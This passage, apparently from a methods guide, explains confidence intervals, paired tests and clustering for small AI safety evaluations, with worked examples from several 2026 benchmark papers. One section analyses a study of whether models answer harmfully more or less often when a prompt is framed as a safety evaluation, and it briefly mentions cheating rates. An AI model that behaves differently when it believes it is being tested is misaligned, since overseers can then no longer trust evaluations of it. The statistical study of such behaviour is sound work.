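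*evalci* reports a bootstrap interval next to every paired test, and the two can disagree. In the running example, a user who chose the permutation (sign-flip) test would see p = 0.065 beside an interval of roughly 2.5 to 32.5 points. The p-value is not significant at the 5% level, but the interval excludes zero, even though both are calculated correctly. For independent pass/fail items, the test, unlike the interval, has a guaranteed false positive rate, so the decision to claim a difference should be based on the test.

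### Is the bootstrap necessary for a simple average?

Many evaluators bootstrap routinely, and Miller cites OpenAI's evaluation software as an example. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary on large, simply sampled tests, because the central limit theorem applies and the formula gives the standard error directly. He makes an exception for complicated estimators or sampling schemes.

Indeed's guide argues that the bootstrap can be appropriate even when it is unnecessary, and that the complicated cases are common. A team that measures accuracy, cost and agreement between graders would need a separate formula for each, and perhaps a new one whenever it changed how it collected the data. Hesterberg describes a similar case at Google, where the effect of an advertisement was estimated with two regression models in sequence. A formula was possible in theory, but someone would have had to derive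 it again after every change to the models.

For simple averages, the bootstrap and the formula give nearly the same interval. In Indeed's simulations with 200 questions and five answers to each, the average interval was 5.92 points wide with the bootstrap and 5.94 points wide with the formula, so the bootstrap is a convenience there. But Miller's argument requires many questions, and a reader who rejects the formula because a safety test has only 40 items has no reason to trust the percentile bootstrap instead.

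### Ratios, F-scores and rankings

The bootstrap is more useful when the result is not an average. Suppose a developer wants to report that model A fails 2.4 times as often as model B (12 failures against 5). A symmetric interval based on the ratio's standard error runs from 0.4 to 4.4. This describes the uncertainty poorly, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit.

To bootstrap the ratio, we draw the same items for both models as before, but divide the failure rates instead of subtracting them. The 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 9. The upper end is so high because in 2.7% of the resamples model B fails only once, and in another 0.5% it never fails, which makes the ratio infinite. The infinite ratios belong at the top of the sorted list, and dropping them would make the interval too short. A formula based on the logarithm of the ratio gives 1.0 to 5.6. The upper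 ends differ because they depend on only five failures, but both intervals include ratios below 2, so we can't claim that A fails at least twice as often.

F-scores are another common case. A developer might test a monitor that flags unsafe answers. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are really unsafe, and its recall is the share of unsafe answers that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

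F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

F1 is not an average over items, so the usual formula for a confidence interval does not apply. Bowyer and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 report omitted confidence intervals for such measures. With the bootstrap, the analyst resamples answers together with their true labels and the monitor's flags, and recalculates F1 each time. Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals are too narrow on small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian interval that starts with one extra count in each cell of the table of labels and flags, much like Anglin's invented observations.

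The same procedure works for a leaderboard. The analyst ranks all the models on each resample and reports the range of ranks each model receives. The procedure also works for averages with several levels, such as Gray Swan's cheating rates (averaged over runs and scenarios), as long as the analyst resamples related items together in whole clusters.

The bootstrap does not work for every statistic. Hesterberg warns that it fails completely for the maximum of a sample. If an evaluator reports the single most harmful answer among 40, about 64% of resamples will contain that answer and none will contain a worse one, even if the model might give worse answers to other prompts.

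## Which methods keep their promised error rates in simulations of small tests?

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true failure rates and so can check a method's error rates directly. The researcher generates thousands of artificial tests, applies the method to each, and measures its coverage or false positive rate. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered items, but all the results below are for independent items, the easiest case for these methods.

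### Intervals for a single failure rate

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 pass/fail tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even at 100 items, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The percentile bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples per test, also fell short of 95%. Both kinds of interval were wider than their coverage required.

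Suppose model B in the running example has a true failure rate of exactly 12.5%. The standard interval then contains the true rate in only 88% of 40-item tests. In 11% of tests, model B fails two items or fewer, and the interval ends below 12.5%. The observed rate in these tests is too low, which also makes the interval too short because the formula calculates the spread from that rate. The interval lies entirely above 12.5% in less than 1% of tests. When failures are uncommon and the standard interval misses the true rate, it nearly always makes the model look safer than it is.

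The 92.5% figure is an average over all possible rates, and coverage is worse for rare failures. At a true failure rate of 2%, the standard interval on 100 items covers the true rate only about 87% of the time, because 13% of such tests contain no failures and produce a zero-width interval.

The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids this problem by calculating the spread differently. It considers every possible rate p, works out the spread that p itself would produce, and keeps p if the observed rate p̂ is close enough to it:

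|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For model B, the Wilson interval is 5.5% to 26.1%, compared with 2.3% to 22.7% from the standard formula. If the true rate is 12.5%, the Wilson interval contains it in 97% of 40-item tests.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all rates as equally plausible. After *f* failures and *s* safe answers, the updated plausibilities follow the Beta(1 + f, 1 + s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For model B it runs from 5.6% to 26.2%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

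The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulation, even on the smallest tests. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

The Wilson interval also performed well in other simulations. Anglin found that with fewer than 50 items, the coverage of normal-theory intervals was often under 90% for high success rates and sometimes as low as 60%. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals performed well, as did Anglin's own interval, which adds invented observations. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tested the Wilson interval on simulated AI agents that either always succeed or always fail at most tasks. The interval's coverage stayed near 95% even with one run per task.

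### When the prior matches the simulation

The Bayesian interval was guaranteed to do well in the main simulation because it assumes that all rates are equally likely, and the simulation drew the rates that way. When this assumption holds, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average, whatever the size of the test. The Wilson interval doesn't assume any distribution of rates, so its good result is more informative.

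Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong priors. They drew the true rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, but still calculated the intervals as if all rates were equally likely. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on small tests, but the problem faded quickly as the number of items grew. Results were similar for fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. None of these variations concentrated on failure rates of 1% or 2%, which are common in safety tests.

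### Intervals for the difference between two models

To simulate paired results, Bowyer and colleagues drew a success rate for each model and a correlation between the models, which was usually positive. For each item they then generated two correlated normal numbers, one per model, and a model passed if its number was above zero. On small tests, the standard paired 95% interval and the bootstrap both contained the true difference far less than 95% of the time. A Bayesian interval that assumed the data were generated this way did well, and it remained at least as good as the standard interval when its priors were wrong.

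These results apply mainly to comparisons of very unequal models, because two success rates drawn independently from 0 to 1 differ by 33 points on average. When Bowyer and colleagues instead gave both models the same success rate, the standard and Bayesian paired intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval was more robust when the success rates differed by 3 or 8 points.

Arawjo tested many more methods in September 2026, in a study that accompanies a software package called evalstats. (The package also handles multiple comparisons and errors by automated graders.) The study used two kinds of data:

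- **Synthetic data** came from distributions that Arawjo specified. For 0/1 results, these included pass rates from 2% to 98%, along with deliberately lopsided cases in which almost all the discordant items favour one model.
- **Real data** came from public benchmarks. Arawjo treated a model's results on a whole benchmark as the population, and drew small samples from it.

The method that Arawjo recommends for paired 0/1 data is the Bonett-Price interval. It adds one imaginary item that only model A fails and one that only model B fails, and then applies the usual formula. If A alone fails *b* of *n* items and B alone fails *c*, the calculation is

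q_A = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and q_B = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

(q_A − q_B) ± 1.96 × √((q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²)/(n + 2))

In the running example, the Bonett-Price interval is 0.6 to 32.7 points, and the percentile bootstrap interval is 2.5 to 32.5. The two methods differ more when all the discordant items favour one model. If model A alone fails 4 of 40 items and model B alone fails none, the bootstrap interval is 2.5 to 20 points, but the Bonett-Price interval is −1.5 to 20.6, which includes zero.

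The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for paired 0/1 data in Arawjo's study.

| Method | Synthetic, 15 items | Synthetic, 100 items | Real, 15 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 85.6% | 78.2% | 94.5% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 59.1% | 87.9% | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Bayesian paired | 98.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
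| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

On 0/1 data, the BCa and studentised bootstraps did no better than the percentile bootstrap they are meant to improve on, and usually did worse. Studentising did improve coverage on continuous scores, from 91.7% to 94.2% with 15 items.

### Why the bootstrap did worse on synthetic data

The bootstrap does especially badly in the lopsided cases. In one of them, model A fails 10% of items and model B fails 2%, and B never fails an item that A passes. The true gap is 8 points, but 29% of 15-item tests contain no discordant items. Every resample of such a test has a gap of zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true gap. The percentile bootstrap interval therefore covers the true gap only about 71% of the time. With 100 items, a test with no discordant items is very unlikely.

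This happens much less often when both models fail a substantial share of the items and each passes some that the other fails. That may be why the bootstrap did better on the real benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Arawjo does not report how much of the gap between synthetic and real data comes from the lopsided cases. The synthetic data also include pass rates close to 0% and 100%, which leave few discordant items.

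The synthetic suite is full of extreme cases, but such cases are ordinary in safety testing, where one model might fail 10% of items and another 2%. For such comparisons, the synthetic results are probably more relevant than those from knowledge benchmarks.

### Two assessments of the Bayesian paired interval

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian paired interval and Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price, but their results differ less than their recommendations. Bowyer and colleagues did not test Bonett-Price, so their finding that the non-Bayesian methods performed badly does not apply to it. In Arawjo's study, both intervals averaged above 95% coverage.

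Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price because of its results in the worst cases. In the least favourable synthetic setting, its coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. When the models were equally good, Bonett-Price wrongly excluded zero 1.2% of the time and the Bayesian interval 2.3%. However, the Bayesian interval detected real differences slightly more often (24% against 20%).

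Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian paired method gets worse above about 125 items. This is surprising, since more data should make the prior matter less. A likely cause is the way the interval is calculated. Bowyer and colleagues' software draws 10,000 combinations of rates and correlation from the prior and gives more weight to those that fit the data. With more items, fewer combinations fit well, so the ends of the interval depend on a handful of them. If so, a better sampling method would solve the problem. For a test of 40 items, either interval is defensible, but Bonett-Price needs only a pocket calculator and gives the same answer every time.

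### False positives and power on pass/fail data

A method can have poor coverage and still produce few false positives. When a test has no discordant items, for example, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0, which would miss a true gap of 8 points but is correct if the models are equally safe. In Arawjo's synthetic 0/1 data, the bootstrap test had a false positive rate of only 2.9%, even though the bootstrap intervals had very poor coverage.

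The next table shows power averaged over true differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, which are about 9 and 18 percentage points for a model that fails 30% of items. The data are synthetic.

| Test | False positives, 0/1 data | Power, 0/1 data | False positives, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (sign-flip) | 1.0% | 28% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 28% | – | – |
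| McNemar mid-p | 1.9% | 33% | – | – |
| Paired t-test | 2.8% | 37% | 4.9% | 54% |
| Bootstrap | 2.9% | 37% | 6.6% | 58% |

The permutation test and exact McNemar give the same results on 0/1 data. Their false positive rate is far below 5%, partly because they cannot reject with fewer than six discordant items, and many of the simulated tests have fewer. The mid-p version can reject with five.

Averaged over many settings, the paired t-test looks best on 0/1 data, with more power than mid-p and a false positive rate still below 5%. (It uses the same statistic as the paired z-test but looks it up in Student's t distribution, which gives p = 0.033 for the running example.) But its false positive rate can be higher for a particular number of discordant items. Suppose a 40-item test has exactly four. The t-test gives p = 0.044 when all four favour the same model, which happens 12.5% of the time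 if the models are equally safe, so its false positive rate is 12.5% in this case. The exact and mid-p versions do not reject when all four favour the same model.

Arawjo ran only 300 simulated tests per setting, so an estimated false positive rate near 5% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues avoided this noise by calculating the probability of every possible outcome. For tests of 10 to 30 pairs, they found average false positive rates of 0.9% for exact McNemar, 2.1% for mid-p and 3.5% for the plain chi-squared version. The plain version's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of all their scenarios but never went above 5.4%.

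They also calculated that the exact test needs 49 items on average to detect a 25-point gap 80% of the time, compared with 43 for mid-p. For a 15-point gap, the exact test needs 113 items and mid-p needs 104. This adds to the case for mid-p when experts must be paid to write each item. In the running example, mid-p and the Bonett-Price interval also both indicate a difference, while the exact test does not.

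### False positives on continuous scores

On continuous scores, Arawjo found that the permutation test and the paired t-test had almost the same error rates and power. The bootstrap test had more power, but only because it rejected too readily. Its false positive rate was 7.0% at 20 items and 5.5% at 100. Hesterberg's analysis of why bootstrap intervals are too narrow predicts a similar rate, about 7.2%, for 20 normally distributed scores.

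On ratings from 1 to 5, the permutation test was more conservative than the t-test, with a false positive rate of 2.7% versus 4.7% and power of 43% versus 49%. Whole-number ratings produce many ties between the shuffled and observed totals, and the permutation test counts every tie as evidence against a difference.

A much larger simulation comes from research on search engines, where the statistical problem is similar because systems are often compared by their scores on a few dozen topics. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, fitted statistical models to the scores of real search systems, used them to simulate tests of 25, 50 and 100 topics, and calculated more than 500 million p-values. With 50 topics, the false positive rate was 5.0% for both the t-test and the permutation test, and 5.9% for the bootstrap test. The researchers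 recommend the t-test for averages, because it is simpler, and the permutation test for other statistics.

Urbano and colleagues also counted how often a significant result favoured the worse system. When one system was better by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the t-test found a significant difference in 9.5% of 50-topic tests. About 7% of those results favoured the worse system. A significant result from a test with little power can therefore favour the worse system, even when the test's false positive rate is correct.

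*Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) simulated the same tests and reached a different conclusion. The permutation test again had the expected false positive rate, but the t-test and the bootstrap had rates below 5%. Urbano and colleagues point out that this simulation generated new results for the same topics, whereas theirs generated new topics. The two studies therefore address different questions, much as comparing models on a fixed list of prompts differs from comparing them on the wider population of prompts.

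### What happens when the models are not exchangeable

To measure false positives on real data, Arawjo created pairs of models with no true difference by randomly swapping two models' real scores on each item. This swapping also makes the models exchangeable, which the permutation test assumes, so the test's good results on these data cannot show how it performs when that assumption fails. The synthetic continuous scores are not much more demanding, because models with no true difference draw their scores from the same distribution.

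The symmetry assumption matters for graded scores but not for independent 0/1 items, where equal failure rates already make the differences symmetric. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also assumes symmetric differences. Arawjo recommends it for graded scores, but Urbano and colleagues advise researchers to stop using it to compare averages, because its false positive rate was too high and rose with the number of topics. Their simulation gave both systems the same distribution of scores but did not swap the scores topic by topic, so the differences could be asymmetric. The permutation test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% under these conditions, which is better evidence of its robustness than a simulation with swapped scores.

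Even so, two systems with the same distribution of scores are an easier case than two models with the same average score but different kinds of failure. None of these simulations included a pair like that in the earlier harm-score example, where one model is often slightly worse and the other is rarely but severely worse.

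## How should related test items be handled?

So far, the sign-flip test and the bootstrap have treated the 40 prompts in the running example as independent, but the prompts are variants of eight scenarios. If model A misuses a colleague's password in one variant, it will probably do so in the next, so the second failure adds little information. The seven prompts in scenarios 1 and 2 that only A failed may therefore reflect just two weaknesses.

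Both methods still work if the resampling unit is the scenario instead of the prompt. That change removes most of the apparent evidence against model A.

### How much information is lost

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar two items from the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different clusters, and 1 if they always give the same result. If a cluster has *m* items and each result has variance σ², the variance of the cluster's total is

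mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the m items in a cluster were independent, their total score would have variance mσ², where σ² is the variance of one item's score. The rest of the total's variance comes from covariances between the items. Clustering multiplies the variance of the test average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect, where ρ is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

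When two models are compared, ρ must describe the per-item differences between them. A scenario's difficulty cancels out of these differences if it is equally hard for both models, so a design effect measured on one model's failure rate may be wrong for the comparison. In the running example, the estimated ρ of the differences is 0.386, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.386 = 2.54, and the 40 prompts give about as much information as 16 independent ones.

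If that estimate is right, writing more variants would hardly help. Ten variants per scenario would raise the equivalent number from 16 to 18, and adding even more could never raise it above 21. Sixteen scenarios with five variants each would also use 80 prompts but would raise it to 31. An estimate of ρ from eight scenarios is very rough, but it is generally better to add scenarios before variants unless ρ is close to zero.

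### The clustered standard error

The clustered standard error estimates the extra variance directly, without assuming that every pair of items has the same correlation. For a paired comparison, Miller gives a formula equivalent to

SE = √(Σ D_c²)/n

where D_c is the sum, over the items in cluster *c*, of each difference minus the overall average difference. Squaring the sum for a whole cluster brings in the products between its items. If the items are uncorrelated, these products roughly cancel and the formula returns the ordinary standard error.

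In the running example, a scenario with an average gap would have a total of 5 × 0.175 = 0.875. Subtracting this from each of the eight scenario totals (+4, +3, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and −2), squaring the differences and adding them gives 24.875. The standard error is (√24.875)/40 = 0.125, or 12.5 points, compared with 7.9 points if the prompts are treated as independent. Many programs also multiply the variance by 8/7 because the average came from the same eight scenarios, which raises the standard error to 13.3 points.

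Miller measured the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each maths problem in ten languages. The last column below comes from squaring the ratio to get the design effect.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered/ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent items |
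|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and its ratio implies a ρ of roughly 0.09, compared with 0.28 for MGSM. None of these is a safety test, and the ratios describe single models' scores, so they can't be applied to a safety comparison. They do show that the size of the correction is hard to guess.

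### Resampling and flipping whole scenarios

The cluster bootstrap draws eight scenarios with replacement, keeping all five prompts and both models' results for each one. Across resamples, the gap between the models has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, the same as the clustered standard error without the 8/7 correction. The percentile interval runs from −5 to 42.5 points. Model A does at least as well as model B in 9.4% of resamples, compared with 1.7% when we drew single prompts.

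The cluster sign-flip test reverses the sign of a whole scenario's total. Three scenarios have a total of zero, so flipping them changes nothing. The other five have totals of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, ignoring signs, and 2^5 = 32 sign patterns. If all five favoured the same model, the overall total would be 11. Reversing a scenario lowers this by twice its size, so the total stays at 7 or more only if the reversed scenarios add up to 2 or less. Five patterns meet this condition:

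- no scenario reversed
- either one of the 1s reversed (two patterns)
- both 1s reversed
- the 2 reversed, which is the observed pattern

Their mirror images favour model B by as much, so p = 10/32 = 0.31.

| | Prompts as units | Scenarios as units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 7.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard 95% interval | 2 to 33 | −7 to 42 |
| Bootstrap 95% interval | 2.5 to 32.5 | −5 to 42.5 |
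| Sign-flip p-value | 0.065 | 0.31 |

With five nonzero totals, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so the test could not have reached the 5% level even if all five scenarios had favoured model B. Reaching that level requires at least six nonzero totals, for which the minimum is 2/64 = 0.031. By Miller's formula, the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time is about 35 points, up from about 22 in the item-level calculation, so p = 0.31 is very weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

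Clustering by scenario is right for a claim about new scenarios. But a developer might care only about these eight and treat only the variants as a sample. The standard error then depends only on variation within scenarios, and it falls to 6.1 points. So the data give strong evidence that A is worse on these eight scenarios, but hardly any that it would be worse on another eight.

### Why few clusters make the usual methods too optimistic

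When clusters are the same size, a clustered analysis of a simple average is the same as an ordinary analysis of the cluster averages. The running example is therefore a sample of eight cluster averages, however many prompts it contains. The basic bootstrap omits two small-sample corrections, one to the variance and one to the multiplier of 1.96. Both now depend on the number of clusters instead of the number of items.

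If the eight scenario averages were normally distributed, the uncorrected 95% interval would miss the true gap 10.9% of the time instead of 5%. The 8/7 correction only reduces this to 9.1%. Also replacing 1.96 with 2.36, the value from Student's t distribution for eight observations, removes the remaining error for normal data. With both corrections, the interval in the running example is −14 to 49 points, and p = 0.23. The percentile cluster bootstrap makes neither correction, so its interval of −5 to 42.5 points is also too short.

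Clusters of very different sizes make the problem worse. If one scenario supplied half of the prompts, chance variation in its results would dominate both the average and the estimated spread. A count of eight clusters would then overstate the amount of evidence, and the t correction would be too small.

Economists faced this problem earlier, in studies that compare a handful of states or regions. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller (2008) simulated regressions with few clusters. They report that standard tests can produce too many false positives with five to thirty clusters, and that their preferred method can reduce a false positive rate of 10% to the intended 5%.

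### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in each resample and changes the signs of the clusters' residuals, the parts of the data that the fitted model does not explain. The ordinary cluster bootstrap instead leaves some clusters out of each resample and repeats others.

1. Fit the model with the null hypothesis imposed, and calculate the residuals.
2. For each cluster, toss a coin and either keep all its residuals or reverse all their signs.
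3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values to make an artificial data set.
4. Refit the model and calculate the clustered t-statistic.
5. Repeat many times and count how often this statistic is at least as extreme as the original one.

For the average difference between two models, every fitted value is zero under the null hypothesis, so the residuals are the differences themselves. Flipping the signs of a cluster's residuals flips the sign of its total, so the wild cluster bootstrap is the same as the cluster sign-flip test here. As with single items, using a t-statistic doesn't change the result when the clusters are the same size. The wild cluster bootstrap therefore also gives p = 0.31 for the running example, apart from random error from sampling the sign patterns.

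An analyst could subtract the observed gap from the differences instead of imposing the null. All eight scenarios would then have nonzero residuals, giving 256 patterns. If the analyst compares plain averages, 56 of these patterns are at least as extreme as the data, so p = 0.22. But the extra patterns come from subtracting an estimate and add no information about the scenarios. Cameron and colleagues recommend imposing the null.

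### What the proofs assume

Cameron and colleagues' theoretical argument for their method assumes a growing number of clusters, and they use simulations to support it when there are few. In *Randomization Tests Under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, Ivan Canay, Joseph Romano and Azeem Shaikh (2017) instead keep the number of clusters fixed and let the number of observations in each one grow. If each cluster's estimate is approximately normal around the same true value, and the estimates are approximately independent, then under the null hypothesis they are nearly symmetric around zero. Sign flips therefore give approximately the right false positive rate, even when there are few clusters and some are more variable than others.

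Canay, Andres Santos and Shaikh (2021) applied this reasoning to the wild bootstrap in *The Wild Bootstrap with a "Small" Number of "Large" Clusters*. A version that does not divide by the standard error is valid under restrictions on how much the explanatory variables differ between clusters. The version that does, using t-statistics, can reject the null hypothesis slightly too often, but the excess falls exponentially as clusters are added.

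Safety tests fit these assumptions badly. Five variants are too few for a scenario's average to be close to normal, and the true gap between two models probably differs from one scenario to another. The sign-flip test then assumes that the population of scenario gaps is symmetric around zero when the models are equally safe overall. Suppose A fails one more variant than B in 80% of scenarios, and B fails four more than A in the other 20%. The average gap is zero, but a test with eight scenarios has a 17% chance of including none in which B does worse, and the sign-flip test then gives p = 2/256 = 0.008. A t-test on the scenario averages goes wrong on the same samples, because resampling and t-tests alike can't correct for a kind of scenario missing from the test.

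The cluster sign-flip test seems the best default when comparing models on few scenarios. It is exact if the cluster differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, and it can't produce a very small p-value from only a few clusters.

### Modelling the clusters

Another approach is a Bayesian interval based on a statistical model of the clusters, which Bowyer and colleagues tested in a simulation. They drew an overall success rate for one AI model, gave each cluster its own rate scattered around it, and then drew pass/fail results for the items. On small tests, the intervals from both ordinary and clustered standard errors contained the true rate too rarely. Of the methods compared, only the Bayesian interval contained it as often as it should at every test size.

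The calculation uses the same weighted sampling as the Bayesian paired interval, but replaces the correlation between models with the scatter between clusters. An analyst has to specify how clusters vary, but the interval then accounts for uncertainty about how strongly the items are related.

The simulation favours this method because its data came from the distributions that the method assumes, as in the simulations of independent items, and because the clustering was very strong. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* controls the scatter, and ρ averages about 0.6 over the values of *d* that the simulation draws, twice the rough figure for MGSM. The comparison also left out a t-test on cluster averages and the wild cluster bootstrap. It is therefore good evidence that a clustered standard error doesn't make a small test reliable, but weaker evidence that only a Bayesian model can.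 The simulation also covers only one AI model's success rate, so comparing two AI models would need a statistical model of both the pairing and the clusters.

### Which items belong together?

All of these methods require defined clusters. Clustered standard errors assume that clusters are drawn independently, so items from the same passage, source document or template should be in the same cluster. Where groups are nested, the resampling unit should be the widest group whose members are likely to have correlated results. Repeated runs of the same item form another level within these groups.

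Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, checked their choice at more than one level. Their benchmark has 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, such as whether a rule allows an agent to send data to a particular recipient. They measured how much that fact changed the behaviour of six models. For one Qwen model, changing the fact shifted explicit safety verdicts by 73 points but the choice of action by only 42.

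The main intervals come from resampling the 300 pairs. But many pairs share a template, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 43 template families as clusters, and again with 51 groups that also separate the templates by type of task. They then left out each family in turn. The conclusions held, except for one effect that was already close to zero.

Some of the p-values in this check are still too small to take literally. With 43 families as clusters, the test of whether the set of available actions affects the six models differently gives p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷⁵. A sign-flip test on 43 families cannot give a p-value below 2/2^43, or about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The much smaller value comes from the far tail of a large-sample formula, and 43 families are too few to support it, though the conclusion that the models are affected differently is safe.

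In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) started from records of AI agents using tools, cut each one off at a risky decision, and edited the situation in various ways. This produced 1,249 items from 152 source records, about eight per record. They compared how often each of 20 models acted unsafely when the request could be carried out safely and when it could not. To get intervals, they treated each source record as a cluster and resampled whole records.

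Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely on 7.0% of items with a safe option and 26.8% of items without one, a difference of 19.8 points. Shang and colleagues' interval for this difference, which allows for clustering, is 14.3 to 25.6 points. For the same rates, the ordinary formula, which treats all items as independent, would give 15.8 to 23.8. Across the 20 models, their intervals are about 1.3 to 1.6 times as wide as the ordinary ones. All of their intervals exclude zero, so allowing for clustering here made the estimates less precise without changing the direction of the differences.

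The effect of clustering can also vary between models on the same benchmark. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect users from rental scams. They built 20 scenario families, each with 15 versions of a conversation: one legitimate case and four kinds of scam, each in three styles of wording. The table compares their intervals, which they got by resampling families, with intervals from the ordinary formula for the 240 scam conversations.

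| Model | Intervened | Interval by family | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 13.3% to 37.1% | 18.8% to 29.6% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 44.6% to 66.7% | 49.1% to 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 44.6% to 55.4% | 43.7% to 56.3% |

The clustered interval is more than twice as wide as the ordinary one for Llama, but slightly narrower for GPT-4.1-mini. Every family contains the same mix of scams, so a model that reliably catches some kinds and misses others will have a similar catch rate in each family. Results within a family are then negatively correlated, and the design effect falls below 1. A correction estimated on one model could therefore be badly wrong for another.

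These intervals have two weaknesses. By Hesterberg's figures for normal data, the percentile bootstrap with 20 clusters misses the true value about 7% of the time instead of 5%. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, never intervened, so its interval runs from 0% to 0%. Resampling families instead of conversations doesn't widen that interval, because every family has the same result.

Clustering sometimes makes little difference. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, ranked four models by the research ideas they proposed, using 1,200 pairwise comparisons based on 200 sets of papers. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

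### A study of 20 items with two p-values

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt is framed as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 items, each with two wordings and three framings (an evaluation, a live user request and a neutral request), and collected seven answers to each combination. This gave them 840 answers per model but only 20 clusters, one per item.

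One test compares the base version of OLMo-3 with the version trained to follow instructions. Moving from the neutral to the evaluation framing raised the number of harmful answers out of 280 from about 55 to 73 in the base model and lowered it from 18 to 10 in the instruction-trained model. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item gave a coefficient of −0.99 for the difference between these two framing effects, with a standard error of 0.44 and p = 0.025. A studentised cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18.

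Burnat and Davidson kept 0.025 as their main result. They argue that the coefficient is stable, since 99.5% of resamples gave it the same sign. In their view, a few resamples with almost no harmful answers had unstable standard errors, which inflated the studentised statistic and therefore the p-value. They describe this as a known problem with rare events and few clusters.

The evidence they give for the second point counts against it. A studentised bootstrap divides by each resample's standard error, so a large standard error makes the statistic smaller. They report that the median resampled standard error was 0.42 and that a quarter of the values were above 0.73. Those large values would tend to lower the p-value. For 18% of resamples to be more extreme than the data, many of them must have had standard errors that were too small for the actual error in the coefficient, as we would expect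 with few clusters. Resamples with almost no harmful answers might also have produced some standard errors close to zero, but we can't tell from the reported median and upper quartile. Recalculating the p-value without those resamples would settle the question.

A better argument is that the sign of the contrast almost never changed across resamples, although about 36% of them would leave out the item that produced 29 of the trained model's 48 harmful answers. The sign therefore does not depend on that item alone. But counting signs is a form of percentile bootstrap, which understates uncertainty when there are few clusters. The trained model's harmful answers came from only 8 of the 20 items, so the contrast has fewer informative clusters than the item count suggests.

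The instability of the standard error also doesn't favour the p-value of 0.025, which uses the same kind of standard error on the same 20 items. If the standard error varies so much between resamples, the value of 0.44 from the original data isn't reliable either. Using Student's t distribution for 20 clusters would by itself raise p from 0.025 to about 0.04. The regression failed in 26 of the 1,000 resamples, but this matters little, since counting all of them as extreme would raise p only from 0.18 to 0.20.

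Burnat and Davidson chose the regression in advance, which is a good reason to report its p-value, but the bootstrap shouldn't be dismissed, because they say that 20 items is near the lower limit for clustered standard errors. For refusals, which were much more common than harmful answers, the two methods nearly agreed (p = 0.050 and 0.062).

A sign-flip test by item would avoid the disputed standard error. For each item, the analyst would subtract the base model's change in harmful answers from the trained model's change, then flip the signs of the 20 differences. The published figures aren't detailed enough for this test, but they do allow a simpler comparison. The trained model's rate of harmful answers was lower under the evaluation framing than under the live-user framing on six items, higher on none and the same on 14. The paper reports p = 0.024 from a Wilcoxon test, which must come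 from a large-sample approximation, because the exact p-value with six nonzero differences can't be below 2/64 = 0.031. That is still under 0.05, so the result remains significant under the exact test. The contrast between the base and trained models is only suggestive until someone repeats it with more items.

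## How should repeated answers from the same model be counted?

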